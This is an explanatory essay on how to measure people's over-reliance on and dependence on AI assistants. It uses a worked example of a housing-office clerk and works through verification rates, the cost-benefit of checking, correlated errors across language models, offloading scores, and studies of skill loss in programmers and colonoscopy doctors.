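
verification rate = used outputs that the person independently checked ÷ all outputs used

With the first assistant, the clerk checked 100 of 500 answers and discarded the five she found to be wrong. She had checked 95 of the 495 answers she used, a rate of 0.19. This rate excludes the five checks that caught errors, so an operator should also report how many outputs people checked and then rejected.

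In practice much of the information will be missing. Suppose the clerk uses 200 answers in a month, and the office has these records.

| What the office knows | Answers |
|---|---|
| She opened the statute from the chat | 60 |
| The log is complete and contains no sign of a check | 100 |
| There is no log, because she used the phone app | 40 |

If the office counts the 40 phone answers as unchecked, her checking rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. If it leaves them out, the rate is 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5%. If she checked all 40, the rate would be 100 ÷ 200, or 50%.

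These figures all assume that she checked an answer if the log shows she opened the statute, and didn't check it otherwise. But she may not have read the statute any of the 60 times she opened it, and she may have looked up the other 140 answers in the printed copy on her desk. The records alone are consistent with any checking rate from 0% to 100%.

To narrow this down, the office arranges for a colleague to sit with her while she deals with another 80 answers. For 40 of these, the log shows that she opened the statute, and the colleague finds that she really compared it with the answer 32 times (80%). For the other 40, the log contains no trace, but she checked ten of them (25%) in the printed copy. Applying these shares to the month's records gives a better estimate:

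(60 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.25) ÷ 160 = 73 ÷ 160 = 46%

This rate covers only the answers with a log. If the 40 phone answers, which have no log, are included, the rate is 36.5% if she checked none of them and 56.5% if she checked them all. The lower end seems more likely, because she probably uses the phone when she is away from her desk and the printed statute. Leaving out the phone answers would hide this, because doing so assumes that she checks equally often wherever she is.

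The estimate is also uncertain because the colleague watched so few answers. With ten checks among 40 untraced answers, the true share of untraced answers that were checked could plausibly be from about 14% to 40%. That alone would put the rate for the logged answers between 39% and 55%. Reporting "46%" without a range would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

The rate also depends on what counts as one output. A letter from the assistant may contain ten claims, and the clerk may check only the notice period. Her rate for that letter is 100% if the office counts letters and 10% if it counts claims. Counting claims is more informative, but somebody has to divide each reply into claims and decide which ones a given source could confirm. Either way, the rate doesn't account for how much checking each part deserves, so a greeting gets the same weight as the date on which a tenant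 must leave.

### Testing whether the traces mean anything

Having a colleague watch the clerk is a simple way to validate the traces, but people are likely to check more carefully when watched. When researchers asked participants in pilot tests for the 77-person study to describe their thoughts as they worked, unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervised ones found that talking added to their mental effort. When the researchers asked people to label their behaviour afterwards, they mostly restated what they had done and gave no reasons.

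A short question after a random sample of answers would disturb people less. The question should be about what the source said, as Reichenbach and colleagues did with the gauges, because a person who opened a page without reading it can truthfully say they opened it. The office could then calculate how often a trace reflects a real check and how often a real check leaves no trace. It would need to do this separately for experts and novices, because their knowledge affects the logs so differently.

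Traces of checking should also predict who catches errors. An operator could plant a few harmless mistakes, with users' consent, and see whether people who usually leave such traces catch more of them. Checking scores passed a test of this kind in the second Bahner experiment, where scores from the correct diagnoses differed between students who caught the wrong one and those who didn't. A chat service would have to repeat the test on more than one kind of task, with people whose data it hadn't used to design the measure. Four of the five patterns in the 77-person study came from a single task, so they give little reason to expect a measure to work on other tasks.

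A trace such as opening sources might not measure checking, even if it predicts who catches errors. People who know the subject may open more sources and also catch more errors, without the sources having helped them. An operator could test whether opening sources helps by making them easier to open for a random half of users. If those users open many more sources but catch no more planted errors than the other half, the extra openings weren't useful checks.

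The results would hold only while people kept behaving the same way. If managers began to judge staff by their verification rates, a clerk could raise hers by opening the statute each time without reading it. The office would then have to test again how well opening the statute indicates that someone checked the output.

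## How much checking can be expected?

The clerk's estimated checking rate of 46% might be far too low, or she might be spending her mornings checking answers that are hardly ever wrong. Her employer can't tell which without knowing how many of the answers were worth checking.

Moray and Inagaki made a similar argument about automated systems in 2000. They held that an operator is complacent only if she samples her instruments less often than an optimal monitor would. An operator who rarely checks a gauge that seldom changes may be dividing her attention well, even though she will occasionally miss a fault. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that the word "complacency" blames the operator when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Investigators still use the word freely. According to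 the article, British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker incidents they examined going back to 2005.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* develops a standard of this kind. It works out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, then scores how far participants departed from it. In that simulation, the best strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. With a chat assistant, the best strategy usually does depend on reliability, because each check takes time and, if errors are rare, checking may not catch enough of them to justify that time.

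### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule covers most cases. Check an answer when

chance of error × chance the check finds it × loss if missed > cost of checking

This rule is for deciding whether to get more evidence, unlike the rational benchmark, which is for choosing between two answers. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers about notice periods are wrong, the clerk would catch 80% of the errors by opening the statute, and each error that reaches a tenant costs €500. A check is then worth 5% × 80% × €500 = €20, so she should check if it takes €10 of her time.

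Now the office switches to a model that is wrong 1% of the time. The same check saves only €4 and still costs €10, so she should accept the answer without checking. With these figures, checking is not worthwhile when the error rate is below 2.5%. Over 1,000 answers, the two policies compare as follows.

| | Old model, all answers checked | New model, none checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the assistant | 50 | 10 |
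| Errors the clerk catches | 40 | 0 |
| Errors that reach tenants | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of checking | €10,000 | €0 |
| Loss from errors | €5,000 | €5,000 |

Tenants receive ten wrong answers either way, and the office saves €10,000. But the clerk's checking rate has dropped from 100% to 0%, and her plain over-reliance rate has risen from 20% to 100%. Someone who looked only at either rate would think standards had collapsed, even though the change was sensible.

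Some checks are still worthwhile with the better model. At a 1% error rate, a €10 check pays for itself if an error would cost more than €1,250, as a wrong eviction date easily could. It also pays for itself if she intends to reuse the answer. Copying one notice period into 200 letters puts €100,000 at risk, so the check is worth €800. The 1% is also only an average, and if the law changed last month, the error rate on questions about the new rule may be many times higher. An office where nobody ever checks would be slow to notice this, so it should check a small random sample even when no single check pays for itself.

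The rule leaves out the errors that checking can introduce. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the assistant is right, the clerk misreads the statute and sends out her own wrong answer instead. With the new model, those mistakes would cost an average of €4.95 per answer, more than the €4 she saves by catching the assistant's errors. Checking would then make things worse even if it were free.

The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. The clerk spends the time checking, but the tenant bears most of the €500 loss, so a clerk who considered only her own interests might never check anything.

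### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested whether people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%).

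Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. In the small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest maze, a 50 × 50 grid, it reduced over-reliance. Tracing the AI's route instead of solving the maze unaided saves much more work in a maze that large than in a small one.

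The other studies varied how hard the route was to check and how much a correct answer paid. When the researchers wrote the route out as a list of moves ("left, left, up"), which is tedious to follow, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no route. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

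These results suggest that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort checking takes, and that designers can change it. But the benefit the theory predicted in the medium maze didn't appear. Some people who accepted a wrong exit in the largest maze may have tried to solve it and failed. Participants had also practised with the AI and received feedback, so they had some idea how often it was wrong, unlike most users of ordinary services.

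Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations made verification possible. In all five results where verification was possible, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. In 21 of the other 24 results, people with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew how the experiments had turned out.

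Their theory explains why many explanations fail. An AI that classifies film reviews may highlight the words "the special effects wowed me" to support its verdict that a review is positive, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlight shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the AI is right. By contrast, if an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer at once.

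Later evidence mostly fits this account. None of the explanation styles that Casolin and colleagues tested improved reliance, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Citations make checking easier, but they can also persuade people who don't check properly. Microsoft's guidance for product designers warns that the mere presence of sources can increase trust. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises designers to test such features on users before assuming that they help.

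### What makes a check possible

A check has no value if the person can't carry it out, even if it would be worth €20 in theory. She needs evidence that is independent of the AI's answer, the ability to judge that evidence, and enough time. Fok and Weld draw on older research on groups, which found that a member with the right answer can persuade the others only under similar conditions. For instance, the others must know enough to recognize a correct solution, even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

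| Output | Evidence | Can the user judge it? | Time | What a check may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | The test results | Usually | Seconds or minutes | Cases that the tests don't cover, or mistakes the assistant built into tests it wrote |
| A cited fact | The source | Usually | Minutes | A mistake in the source |
| A summary of a long report | The report | Yes, if she reads it | Almost as long as working without the summary | Anything the summary leaves out |
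| A medical suggestion to a layperson | Leaflets, guidelines, a clinician | Rarely without help | Minutes for a leaflet, perhaps days for an appointment | Whether general advice fits her case |
| Personal advice | Facts the advice depends on | The facts, but not the conclusion | Varies | Whether she will be glad she took it |

Many checks work in only one direction. In Fok and Weld's maze example, a valid route proves that there is a way out, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one. Similarly, a reader can confirm any sentence in a summary by finding the passage it came from, but she can't tell whether the summary omitted something, such as the main objection, without reading the full report.

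Long answers are often partly right, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to each claim than to the whole text. Suppose a letter contains ten claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one. Checking the leaving date is worth €32 if a wrong date would cost the tenant €2,000, but checking the office's opening hours is worth only 8 cents if a mistake would cost her €5. Someone who checks only one claim out of ten may therefore have checked the right amount. Checking claims one at a time can still miss problems, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, an answer can be factually accurate and have gaps in its logic.

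When an answer is beyond the user's skill, trying harder to check it may not help much. Suppose 5% of an assistant's suggestions about medicines are wrong and a bad one does €5,000 of harm. If a layperson would find only 10% of the errors in an hour of reading, that hour is worth €25. If a pharmacist would notice 70% of them, asking one is worth €175. The advice to "check important information" doesn't distinguish between these two checks. A person without access to a pharmacist may do best not to act on the suggestion.

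Ibrahim and colleagues point out that as models improve, the outputs become more convincing, so people find it harder to detect the remaining mistakes. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the chance of detecting an error falls from 80% to 40%, the value of the clerk's check falls from €20 to €2. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that measuring over-reliance will become more important. This can be true even if individual users check less, because a service could still find it worthwhile to build cheaper or more effective checks for everyone.

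The rule needs an error rate, and personal advice doesn't have one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, perhaps weeks later, and would call it over-reliance if a user relied on the model and didn't achieve what she wanted. But this would count bad luck as over-reliance, which is Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by results. A user can reasonably check the facts behind the advice. If an assistant recommends leaving a job, she can look up her notice period and what will happen to her pension, but the decision still depends on what she values.

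### Does a second model count as an independent check?

Asking another AI takes seconds, so it is the quickest check available for many questions. The check is less independent the more often the second model makes the same mistakes as the first.

Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly is weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses data in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. Its most common answer was right 48% of the time, and only 52% of the time when at least 80% of its answers agreed. GPT-4.1 is an older model and the questions were chosen to be hard, so the error rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

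Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a user who chose them for a second opinion would have had no way of knowing that they shared errors.

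*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in a subject closer to the clerk's. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but a vote that counts weak and strong models equally could do worse than the best model even if their errors were not shared.

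Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better, and were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that one model's errors say nothing about another's and 1 would mean that they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula:

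effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For these three models, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. It measures how much independent information the votes contain but doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

The correlation also shows how much a second opinion is worth. Suppose the clerk asks two models the same yes/no questions about tenancy law, and each is wrong on 8% of them. An error still costs €500, and checking the statute still reveals 80% of errors.

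| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second model is right when the first is wrong | 92% | 40% |
| Chance that the answer is wrong even though both models agree | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Value of then checking the statute | €3 | €20 |

If the models' errors were independent, she could stop once the models agreed, because checking the statute would cost €10 and save only €3. With the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found, checking would save €20, so she should still do it even when the models agree. Asking the second model is well worth a few seconds, because it would catch 40% of the first one's errors.

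Choosing a model from another company doesn't reliably solve the problem. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time on average. A small model's answer would therefore differ from about a third of the leading model's right answers, and the clerk would have to look into each difference.

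Other evidence is more favourable to mixing model families. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. Checking worked better between families than within a family, and it helped less when the two models' solutions were more similar. It was most useful in mathematics and logic. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that models from different families, each solving a problem without seeing the others' work, could catch errors that one model kept repeating. The share of errors common to the panel was close to zero in mathematics but not in science. Lu and colleagues found more benefit from mixing families than Hossain and colleagues did, perhaps partly because they used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. The two studies also used different tasks.

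Giving a model outside evidence seems to help more than asking it to be critical. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight AI answers to a medical question all agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time across three standard tests. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Retrieving documents with counter-evidence did better, but still changed only 14% to 27% of the wrong answers, along with 3% to 6% of the right ones.

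An operator has good reason to count a second model as an independent check only if it answers without access to the first reply, works from different evidence, and has a record of catching the first model's errors on similar questions. Even then, the check can miss the user's own mistakes. If a clerk tells both models that a tenancy began in March when it began in May, they may calculate the same wrong date.

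### A fairer measure

The rule suggests a different way to count unchecked acceptance. It isn't an established measure, but it avoids blaming people for skipping checks that were pointless or impossible:

avoidable unchecked acceptance = outputs accepted unchecked that were worth checking and possible to check ÷ all outputs that were worth checking and possible to check

Suppose the clerk and a colleague each receive 500 answers from the old model, which is wrong 5% of the time. Each check costs €10.

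| Subject | Answers | Worth checking? | Possible to check? | Clerk checked | Colleague checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and forms | 250 | No | Yes | 20 | 100 |
| Notice periods | 150 | Yes | Yes | 90 | 10 |
| Disputed points of law | 60 | Yes | Not without a lawyer | 0 | 0 |
| Whether to settle with a landlord | 40 | No agreed answer | No | 0 | 0 |

The clerk and her colleague each checked 110 answers and left 78% unchecked. But the clerk skipped 60 of the 150 checks she should have made (40%), while her colleague skipped 140 (93%). Each of these checks would have cost €10 and saved €20, so skipping them cost €600 on average for the clerk and €1,400 for her colleague. Her colleague also spent €1,000 checking answers about opening hours and forms, where mistakes do little damage. An office that reports only skipped checks would miss this waste and might encourage more of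 it.

The 60 answers on disputed points of law don't count against either of them, but they may be the most dangerous. The office should report them separately, because the remedy is to send such questions to a lawyer or stop using the assistant for them. Without separate reporting, an employer could also improve its score by making checks impossible. For example, if it cancelled its subscription to the statutes, the 150 answers about notice periods would drop out of the calculation and nobody would appear to have skipped a check.

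Each possible denominator answers a different question.

| Divide by | What the result shows | What the office needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs used | How much work goes out unchecked | Which outputs people checked |
| Wrong outputs | How many of the assistant's errors people accept | The right answers |
| Outputs worth checking and possible to check | How many sensible checks people skip | Which outputs people checked, plus the error rate, detection rate, loss and cost |

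The last of these is the fairest to the user, but it depends most on estimates. If the error rate for notice periods is 2% instead of 5%, a check is worth €8, and none of the 150 answers is worth checking. The clerk's score of 40% disappears, and her 90 checks waste €180. The result is the same if the error rate stays at 5% but the estimated cost of a mistake to the tenant is €200 instead of €500.

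No single party should set all the inputs. The operator can estimate the error rate by testing the assistant on the office's own questions, separately for each subject and again whenever the model changes. A vendor's average score on a public test is a poor substitute. Planted errors can show how often the office's staff find a mistake when they check. The staff know best how long checking takes, and managers have to allow them that time. If a clerk has forty letters to answer by noon, checking one may mean that another doesn't go out.

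Estimating the size of the loss involves a judgement about other people's interests. Vendors and employers have reasons to underestimate it, so tenants, or a regulator or professional body acting for them, should have a say. The office should settle the figures before it sees anyone's score and publish the results for a range of plausible values.

Even then, the score depends on what the office has told the clerk as much as on the clerk herself. If the office knows that 5% of answers about notice periods are wrong but has never told her, she can't be expected to apply the rule correctly.

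## How is dependency on AI measured over time?

The clerk could apply the checking rule perfectly and still become dependent on the assistant, because dependency is a lasting pattern, not a single act. To detect it, researchers must measure the same person more than once or see what she does without the AI.

Heavy use doesn't establish dependency. Suppose three clerks, Ana, Beth and Carol, have written 95% of their letters with an AI assistant for a year. Before that, each got 80% of her letters right on her own. The office now tests them without the assistant. It also looks back at a day when the assistant was down and each clerk had ten urgent letters to answer.

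| Clerk | Letters written with the assistant | Right in the unaided test | Urgent letters answered during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 80% | 9 of 10 |
| Beth | 95% | 55% | 9 of 10 |
| Carol | 95% | 80% | 2 of 10 |

Three heavy users of AI can have identical usage records even though one isn't dependent on it, another has lost skill, and the third has kept her skill but is no longer willing to use it.

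A trainee who has used the assistant since her first day may do as badly as Beth in the test, but she hasn't lost a skill, because she never learned to write the letters. The office can find out how much the assistant held back her learning only by comparing her with trainees who learned without it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in real records. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a "signature" in their practice records. A stronger signature went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among people who started in the AI era and reached one of those competitions, a larger shift towards the signature went with better performance without AI. The paper suggests that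 some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that the competitions mainly admit the second group. These findings are correlations, but they are a reason not to infer lost skill from practice records alone.

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), usage data cover huge numbers of people but show how they use their existing skills, not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

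### How much of the work people hand over

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure of how much work someone leaves to AI. It compares the steps a person took with the steps she would probably have needed without AI:

offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

n is the number of steps in the observed work, and m is the number of steps in an estimated version done without AI. If the clerk takes 12 steps to produce a letter with the assistant and would have taken 20 without it, her score is (20 − 12) ÷ 20, or 0.40.

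Software records the person's clicks, keystrokes and screen, and language models turn the recording into a list of steps. A model then picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average person would have taken to reach the same result. In one example, a programmer accepted the AI's changes to make a web page fit a phone screen. The model replaced this step with nine, including finding the right files, editing the layout, testing it at several screen sizes and saving the finished version with a description.

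The score depends heavily on these imagined steps. The nine steps included automated tests, which a programmer in a hurry might have skipped, and leaving them out would lower the score. An expert might have needed four steps where the average person needs nine. Every step also counts equally, so choosing how to store the data counts as much as adjusting a margin.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 participants to rate the plausibility of imagined steps from their own work. More than 85% of the steps got at least 3 out of 5, the midpoint of the scale, but only a little over 60% got a 4 or 5. The scores barely changed when the researchers used a different model to generate the imagined steps or reworded some of the recorded ones.

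They also replaced a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the AI-assisted steps with the human-only versions, which should lower the score. The score did fall, by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9% respectively. But replacing 20% of the AI-assisted steps should remove about 20% of the savings on average, so the last drop is smaller than expected.

For the main test, 40 freelance developers each built a small web application, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so the one-hour group should score higher if the measure is valid.

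| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| AI-assisted steps as a share of all steps | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |

The average offloading score was about 46% higher in the one-hour group, although the paper's abstract reports 43%. Both groups had almost the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), so counting AI use alone would not have shown the difference.

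The last row weakens the case for the new measure. Padmakumar and colleagues report that the established measures they tried couldn't tell the groups apart, but they didn't include the share of AI-assisted steps among them. That share did distinguish the groups, and calculating it doesn't require imagining what people would have done without AI.

Both measures also fall when people do more work by hand, even if they use AI as before. If the clerk spends another 20 steps formatting her letter, the assistant still saves her eight steps (she takes 32 instead of 40), but her offloading score drops from 0.40 to 0.20. The four-hour group took more steps without AI (157 on average, compared with 132), which may explain part of its lower score.

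### Does handing over work reduce understanding?

After the task, the developers answered ten questions about how their own application worked, such as how it stored a user's history. A language model compared their answers with the code and scored each one from 0 to 1. Padmakumar and colleagues treated an average of at least 0.33 as good enough.

Across all the developers, the correlation between the offloading score and reaching this level was −0.145. With 40 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.44 to 0.17, so the result is compatible with no link.

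The researchers find a much stronger correlation of −0.440 after excluding the roughly 30% of participants who had moderate or high offloading scores but understood their code well. These participants contradict the expected pattern, so removing them would strengthen the correlation even if the pattern were weak. The two figures also seem to measure understanding differently, the first by the pass mark of 0.33 and the second by the average mark.

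Padmakumar and colleagues treated this group separately because they concluded that high reliance can be appropriate when people are learning. Five of the group's members said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. The researchers suggest using the pattern among the remaining developers to set a threshold for over-reliance. A service would need to know which group a new user belonged to before applying that threshold, and the researchers identified the groups by testing what people understood.

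In the group with high scores and poor understanding, four of the seven people who answered a question about their reasons said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. This is closer to Carol's case than to Beth's. The offloading score doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it measures neither what people can do alone nor what they would be willing to do alone. Repeating it each month would show whether someone was handing over more work, but the score would also rise if the assistant improved or their deadlines became tighter.

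### Learning a skill with AI

Testing people without AI gives more direct evidence about their skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and one group also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

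InfoQ (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The paper also puts the gap at 17%, although the 4.15-point difference it reports is 15.4% of the 27 available points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010). The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, but everyone in it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Completion rates alone would therefore have favored the group that scored lower on the quiz.

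The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how Trio worked. If so, a programmer who learns with AI may be less able to catch the assistant's mistakes later.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

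| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
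| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the last row handed over as much coding as those in the first but scored more than twice as high. This fits the idea that the amount of AI use is a poor guide to learning. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

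The experiment measured whether people learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had. It took about an hour, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

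The pilot studies also showed how hard it is to keep people from using AI in tests of this kind. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure that people complied. If an employer lets staff take an "unaided" test at home, the results may therefore reflect how well they work with AI rather than without it.

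### Doctors after AI arrives

To detect the loss of a skill, researchers need to know how well people performed before they had AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from before AI was introduced at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date.

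The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the AI was off, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% of them were men, up from 38%. Adenomas are more common in older patients and in men, so the change in age would tend to lower detection and the change in sex would tend to raise it. After adjusting for both, the researchers still found lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69), though the average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or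 erosion?* notes that the season, changes in the patient mix and trends over time could also explain the drop in detection. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience would be unlikely to forget within three months how to recognize an adenoma. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI alerting them. This would be no better for patients, but the remedy would be different, because doctors who have stopped concentrating may not need retraining.

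In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The study covered 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

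| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | With AI off, but in use on other days | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, since it occurred while doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary decline would fit lower vigilance better than lost skill.

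Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors paid the AI little attention and so never became dependent on it. It didn't improve their results even while it was on. Their odds ratio after withdrawal was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the study also can't rule out a moderate decline, although one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely.

The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret, because they were still learning. By the final phase, they had been in the study for almost two years on average. They might have improved more over that time without AI, but the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had it. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

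An example shows why the missing comparison group matters. Suppose trainee clerks who use the assistant improve from 50% to 60% in an unaided test over a year, while trainees without it improve from 50% to 75%. Comparing the first group with its own earlier scores shows a gain of 10 points and no loss of skill. Comparing the two groups shows that the trainees with the assistant learned 15 points less:

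effect on learning = (60 − 50) − (75 − 50) = −15 points

Some researchers infer how much people rely on AI by comparing the performance of people with different access to it. Padmakumar and colleagues say that Zhi, Kumar and Lee's *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) takes this approach, treating reliance as a hidden factor behind differences in performance. This avoids having to record every click, but the gap between performance with and without AI also depends on how good the AI is. If Beth gets 80% right with the assistant and 55% without it, the gap is 25 points. A better assistant might raise the 80% to 90% and widen the gap to 35 points, even though her own ability hasn't changed. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to track the unaided score itself.

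### Asking people whether they are dependent

Questionnaires are much easier to run than studies that withdraw AI, and they can cover feelings and habits that a skills test misses. Published scales use different definitions of dependence.

The *Dependence on AI* scale, which Morales-García and colleagues (2024) developed with university students in Peru, combines five items into one score. The items include whether students feel unprotected without access to AI, whether they need its feedback to feel confident in their decisions, and whether they fear that it could replace their abilities. Someone who never uses AI could have that last fear, so a high score may partly reflect worry about the future.

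*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a twelve-item questionnaire with two scores. Six items measure instrumental dependency, or reliance on an LLM for decisions and mental work. The other six measure relationship dependency, or a tendency to treat the LLM as a companion or a being with feelings. The researchers surveyed 526 people in the UK, used half of the responses to find the two groups of items, and confirmed the grouping with the other half.

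This kind of validation shows that the items within each group belong together. It doesn't show that people with high scores have lost a skill, or would leave their work undone if the assistant stopped working. To show either, researchers would have to give the same people the questionnaire and a test without the assistant, preferably more than once.

People may not know how much of their thinking they have handed over to AI. In the study of 40 developers, people's own estimates of how they had divided the thinking with AI correlated at only 0.23 with their offloading scores. Either measure could be wrong, but one can't be used in place of the other. People do notice some of the effects. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI reported learning more, and some AI users said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

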